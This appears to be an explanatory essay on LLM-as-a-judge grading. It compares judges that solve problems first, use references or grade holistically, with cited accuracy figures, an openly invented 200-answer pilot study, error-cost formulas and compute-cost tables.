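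Instruction following lies between these cases. There are many ways to follow an instruction, but people can usually agree on whether an answer does so. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test of 419 pairs of answers. Only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. In 319 pairs, the other answer is deliberately attractive. If the instruction asks for three synonyms of "happy", for example, the other answer might be an elegant paragraph about happiness. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of the pairs.

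GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 838 verdicts. The counts below follow from the accuracies the paper reports for its five subsets.

| Prompt | Right verdicts out of 838 | Average accuracy over the subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Name the better answer | 641 | 77.2% |
| The same, with a list of rules | 708 | 83.7% |
| Rules, and reasoning before the verdict | 681 | 80.2% |
| Rules, and GPT-4's own answer as a reference | 719 | 85.2% |

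Giving the judge rules, for example to prioritize whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, added 67 right verdicts. GPT-4's own answer added only 11 more. Reasoning before the verdict resulted in 27 fewer right verdicts, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favored the more polished answer.

Later models show much the same pattern. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on five sets of human-labelled pairs, two of them from LLMBar. Giving the judges their own answers raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.3%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each figure. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.3%. So on open-ended instructions, a judge's own answer seems to make little difference to accuracy, and the effort is better spent on saying what counts as a good answer.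 But neither experiment included a current reasoning model.

### Can the judge check an answer without finding it?

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. A weak judge might give up and conclude that 8,051 is prime. If it then has to grade by its own answer, it will reject the correct candidate, 83 × 97. A judge that can't factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 and see that the answer is right. It can also reject 87 × 93 by multiplying, since the product is 8,091.

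The difficulty of checking an answer depends on both the question and the answer. If a candidate claims that 8,051 is prime, the judge has no factors to multiply and must look for them itself. It must also do its own work when a candidate claims that an equation has no solution or that a route is the shortest. A good prompt for such tasks therefore names the check (multiply the factors, substitute the root) and has the judge solve the problem only when the check doesn't apply.

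Lu and colleagues compared nine kinds of task. Their judges read the problem and the candidate answer, reasoned, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". Filtering answers through the judge helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT (puzzles that ask for true/false values satisfying a list of conditions), and school and competition mathematics. It helped less on tests of factual and scientific knowledge, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. The experiment had no solve-first condition, so it doesn't show whether judges do better by solving first. But a Sudoku or 3SAT puzzle can have several valid solutions, and a judge that accepted only its own would reject the others.

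Some checks are easy to overlook. There is a well-known shortcut for verifying a matrix product, for example, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. To check whether $AB = C$, a program can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a few repetitions will almost certainly expose a wrong product.

### How often does the judge solve such problems?

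If a problem has one right answer and no easy check, the choice of grading procedure depends on the judge's solve rate, especially on problems that the candidates get wrong. The break-even condition gives the exact threshold. Gozel's pre-test used only a handful of attempts, which is too few to measure the rate.

A low solve rate is a reason not to have the judge solve first, but it doesn't make holistic judgment good. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts. Comparison with human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements.

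Their method is useful as a routine. It first tests the judge's knowledge of the task, then checks how its verdicts change when it gets a reference. If few verdicts change on a sample of questions, and they also agree with human labels, the judge can probably grade similar questions without references. If many change, the judge was guessing or being lenient, and its solve rate is likely to be low as well. Outside references may then be better than either the judge's own weak solutions or its lenient grading without them.

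### Which error costs more?

In best-of-N selection, a false rejection does little harm as long as another correct candidate remains, but a false acceptance can become the final answer. This favors solving first, if the judge is usually right. In an exam, every false rejection takes marks from a student, so the balance favors holistic judgment, or at least a second look at rejected answers.

Even a judge with the official answers can make far more errors of one kind than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The judge agreed with them on 88.3% of the items, while 0.9% were false acceptances and 10.8% were false rejections. Since 72% of the answers were correct, the false acceptance rate was about 3% and the false rejection rate 15%. The judge tended to reject answers that were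 true but not specific enough, and it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1% instead of 72%. A developer could use this judge to select answers, but would have to correct its accuracy figure before reporting it.

Holistic scoring, unlike matching against the judge's own answer, lets a developer change the balance of errors by moving the passing mark. In practice, the scores are often too coarse and unsteady for this to work well. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even for the steadiest judges, only 70–80% of the scores equalled the most common score for the same answer, and for the least steady only 40–50% did.

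The scores also bunched near the top. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected answer, and some judges gave the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in about 27% of pairs on a ten-point scale and 42% on a five-point scale. GPT-4's preferences determined which answer counted as better, so this comparison shows that the scores are coarse but not how often they misjudge correctness.

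One remedy is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score and take their average:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

One way to score an answer is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, the most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Averaging removes the random variation between runs and most of the ties. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores taken from a judge's probabilities were up to 5 percentage points more accurate at comparing pairs of answers than ordinary ten-point scores. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't correct a judge that is confidently too generous.

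### References from a stronger model or a person

A better reference removes the main weakness of solving first. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references made judges fairly reliable even on questions the judges had got wrong. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also reports that models with a reference could accurately judge other answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

Shi and colleagues measured how much a stronger model's reference answer helps judges on open-ended instructions. Judges using their own answers as references averaged 73.3% accuracy. Replacing these with GPT-4o's answers in the same prompt raised accuracy only to 74.0%. A new prompt that explained how to use the reference, for example by checking facts against it, reached 79.1%. A similar prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so most of the gain came from combining the reference with instructions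 for using it.

The weaker judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% with that reference-free prompt to 77.5% with references, but Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Better references also helped more. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

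Strong judges may need references that a person has corrected. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.6% when humans edited the references GPT-4o had written. The paper reports a similar gain for GPT-4o as the judge, from 86.8% to 88.4%, but another of its tables lists 88.9% for what appears to be the same judge with unedited references. If that figure is right, editing didn't help GPT-4o.

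References also helped when a model judged its own answers during training. With references from DeepSeek-V3, a Llama-3-8B model scored 73.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.5 and 53.8 when it judged without them. Language models grade both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect judge preferences.

An outside reference works only if the judge follows it. Many of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested didn't follow references that contradicted their beliefs, and the judges that need help are the most likely to hold wrong beliefs. For short answers, using a matching rule instead of a judge to compare the answer with the reference avoids this problem.

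### Repairs for a judge that uses its own solution

Sometimes the judge's own solution is the only reference available. Several fixes are meant to limit the harm when that solution is wrong, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Voting.** The judge can solve the problem several times, or several judges can solve it, and the most common answer becomes the reference. This removes occasional errors but not errors that most of the solutions share. The closest measurements are of votes on verdicts, not on reference answers. Rao and Callison-Burch took the middle verdict of three language models and found that it did not beat the best single judge on any of their datasets. On one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. They chose the best judge using the same data, which favors that judge, but a vote should do better than this if the judges' errors were independent. In Shi and colleagues' experiment,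 taking the majority of verdicts based on references from different frontier models raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.9%. Voting can work better when all the judges have a good reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three judges together reached a kappa of 0.79 with human labels, higher than any judge alone.

**Abstaining.** When its solutions disagree, the judge can decline to grade and pass the question to a person or a holistic judge, instead of always using the most common answer. This works well against slips but not against misconceptions, which can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Suppose the judge solves each question three times and grades only if at least two answers agree. If each attempt at a question has a 70% chance of being right and the errors spread evenly over 30 wrong values, the judge grades 79% of the time, and the agreed answer is right in 99% of those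 cases. On the average-speed question from earlier, where the judge gives the tempting wrong answer in 70% of its attempts, it grades 94% of the time, and the agreed answer is wrong in 83% of those cases.

**Rechecking mismatches.** When the candidate's answer differs from the judge's, another call can show the judge both solutions and require it to name the first wrong line in the candidate's. If it can't, the rejection is withdrawn. In the triangle example, a judge that had computed 0 would have to find a fault in the right-angle argument for 3, which has none. But the judge may invent a fault or miss a real one. Because only rejections are rechecked, this step can restore correct answers or let wrong ones through, but it can't catch a mistake that led the judge and the candidate to the same answer.

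None of the solve-then-judge experiments described earlier tested this repair. In a related method from Shi and colleagues' comparison, the judge lists each candidate's faults before choosing between them. This raised the eleven judges' accuracy on the adversarial part of LLMBar from 61.7% to 71.5%, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 74.6% to 72.6%. GPT-4o's average over all five datasets fell by a point. Looking for faults seems to help weak judges reject attractive wrong answers, but may do little for stronger ones.

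Lu and colleagues found that judges improved the results most when the answers came from a different family of models, and least when a model judged its own answers. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the answering model's. Training models to reason strengthened this pattern.

Part of the advantage of judging other families may come from the measure, verifier gain, which can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A strong model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from judging its own answers, but it can gain far more by judging weak models from other families. The averages don't separate this effect from a real difference in mistakes between families. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that accurate models from different companies also share many wrong answers. A judge from another family is still a sensible default,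 since it costs nothing extra and should at least reduce self-preference.

A judge can use a program to do arithmetic, substitute a proposed root or run a candidate's code against tests. This prevents slips like the lost minus sign in the triangle, but a program can also carry out a wrong method correctly. For example, a program that averages 30 and 60 returns 45 even when the problem doesn't call for a simple average. Tests can also have gaps, as they did in Gozel's coding experiment.

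### A pilot with 200 labelled answers

A developer can replace much of this reasoning with a pilot test. The pilot needs 200 questions with verified answers and, for each question, one candidate answer from the model that the judge will grade. Using one candidate per question keeps the items independent. The judge solves every question blind, then grades every candidate under each procedure.

It also helps to include a few controls. *GPBam* (2026) is a benchmark of German law exams that takes the median score of three judges from different developers. For each case, it submits three controls: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If a judge gives the first a low score or either of the others a high one, it has a problem that measuring its solve rate won't reveal.

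In this invented example, the judge solved 130 of the 200 questions. Of the candidates, 110 were correct and 90 were wrong. The table shows how many candidates each procedure accepted.

| | Judge right, candidate correct (90) | Judge right, candidate wrong (40) | Judge wrong, candidate correct (20) | Judge wrong, candidate wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind solving | 88 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Self-generated reference | 87 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
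| Holistic judgment | 85 | 14 | 16 | 27 |

Adding up the columns gives the error rates:

| | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Right verdicts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind solving | 20% | 17% | 163 | 85% |
| Self-generated reference | 14% | 26% | 162 | 81% |
| Holistic judgment | 8% | 46% | 150 | 71% |

Blind solving is almost perfect on the 130 questions that the judge solved, but every answer it accepts on the other 70 is wrong. The self-generated reference doesn't help on those 70 either, since the judge accepts about 40% of both correct and wrong candidates when using it. Holistic judgment can still distinguish them somewhat, accepting 80% of the correct candidates and 54% of the wrong ones. These results suggest using blind solving when the judge's blind solutions agree and holistic judgment when they disagree. The developer can test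 this combined procedure on the same 200 answers without new labels.

The pilot results don't establish which procedure gives the most correct verdicts. Suppose blind solving is right on 35 items where holistic judgment is wrong, and wrong on 22 where holistic judgment is right. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The differences in the two error rates are much clearer: blind solving makes 26 fewer false acceptances and 13 more false rejections. With plausible overlaps between the two sets of verdicts, chance would produce a difference as large as either of these less than 1% of the time.

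The decision therefore rests on what the errors cost. If a false rejection is $k$ times as bad as a false acceptance, the total costs are

$$\text{blind: } 15 + 22k \qquad \text{self-generated reference: } 23 + 15k \qquad \text{holistic: } 41 + 9k$$

Grading errors do the least total harm with blind solving when $k$ is below about 1.1, with the self-generated reference when $k$ is between about 1.1 and 3, and with holistic judgment when $k$ is above 3. Above about 5.4, accepting every answer without grading would do even less harm. For best-of-N selection, where false acceptances do the most harm, the developer should choose blind solving. The developer should then repeat the pilot on answers the judge has selected, because selection favors wrong answers that the judge mistakes for correct ones.

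The same labels can correct an estimate of a model's overall accuracy. If the judge accepts a share $A$ of the answers, the share that is really correct is

$$a = \frac{A - \text{FAR}}{1 - \text{FRR} - \text{FAR}}$$

where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. In the pilot, the holistic judge accepted 71% of the answers, and the formula brings this back to the true 55%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a correction based on a small amount of human labelling. With five labelled datasets, the largest error in its estimates was 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

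This correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the holistic judge accepts 60% of a new batch, the formula gives a true accuracy of about 31%. But the pilot had only 90 wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which alone could put the estimate anywhere between 11% and 44%. The new batch may also come from a different model, for which the judge's error rates are different.

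### The cost of grading 16 candidates

Blind solving is much cheaper when each problem has many candidates, because it needs only one solution per problem. The figures below are invented but realistic. The question has 200 tokens, each candidate has 800, and the grading instructions have 200. The judge writes 4,000 tokens to solve the problem and 2,000 to assess a candidate carefully. Reading a token costs one unit, and writing a token costs five.

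| Procedure for 16 candidates | Calls | Cost in thousands of units |
|---|---|---|
| One blind solution, a program compares | 1 | 20 |
| One blind solution, a model compares final answers | 17 | 24 |
| Three blind solutions, a model compares final answers | 19 | 65 |
| Holistic judgment, verdict in 50 tokens | 16 | 23 |
| Holistic judgment with reasoning | 16 | 179 |
| Self-generated reference, with reasoning | 17 | 212 |
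| Recompute prompt | 16 | 339 |

Writing one solution and making 16 short comparisons takes about a seventh as much compute as 16 full judgments. Even with three blind solutions, the total is still much lower than for full judgments, so a developer can check whether the judge's solutions agree. Brief holistic verdicts take about as much compute as a shared solution for 16 candidates, and far less for one.

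The number of judgments grows quickly when a judge compares every pair of candidates. Shi and colleagues compared every pair among five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, which took 600,000 judgments. With 16 candidates, there are 120 pairs per problem, or 240 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

A reference from a stronger model can be cheap by comparison. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 60,000 references in that experiment for about $40. The references answered general instructions, and a reasoning model solving hard mathematics would cost more. But when 16 candidates are graded against the same solution, that solution adds little to the price of each verdict, so it makes sense to pay for a stronger solution before paying for longer judgments.
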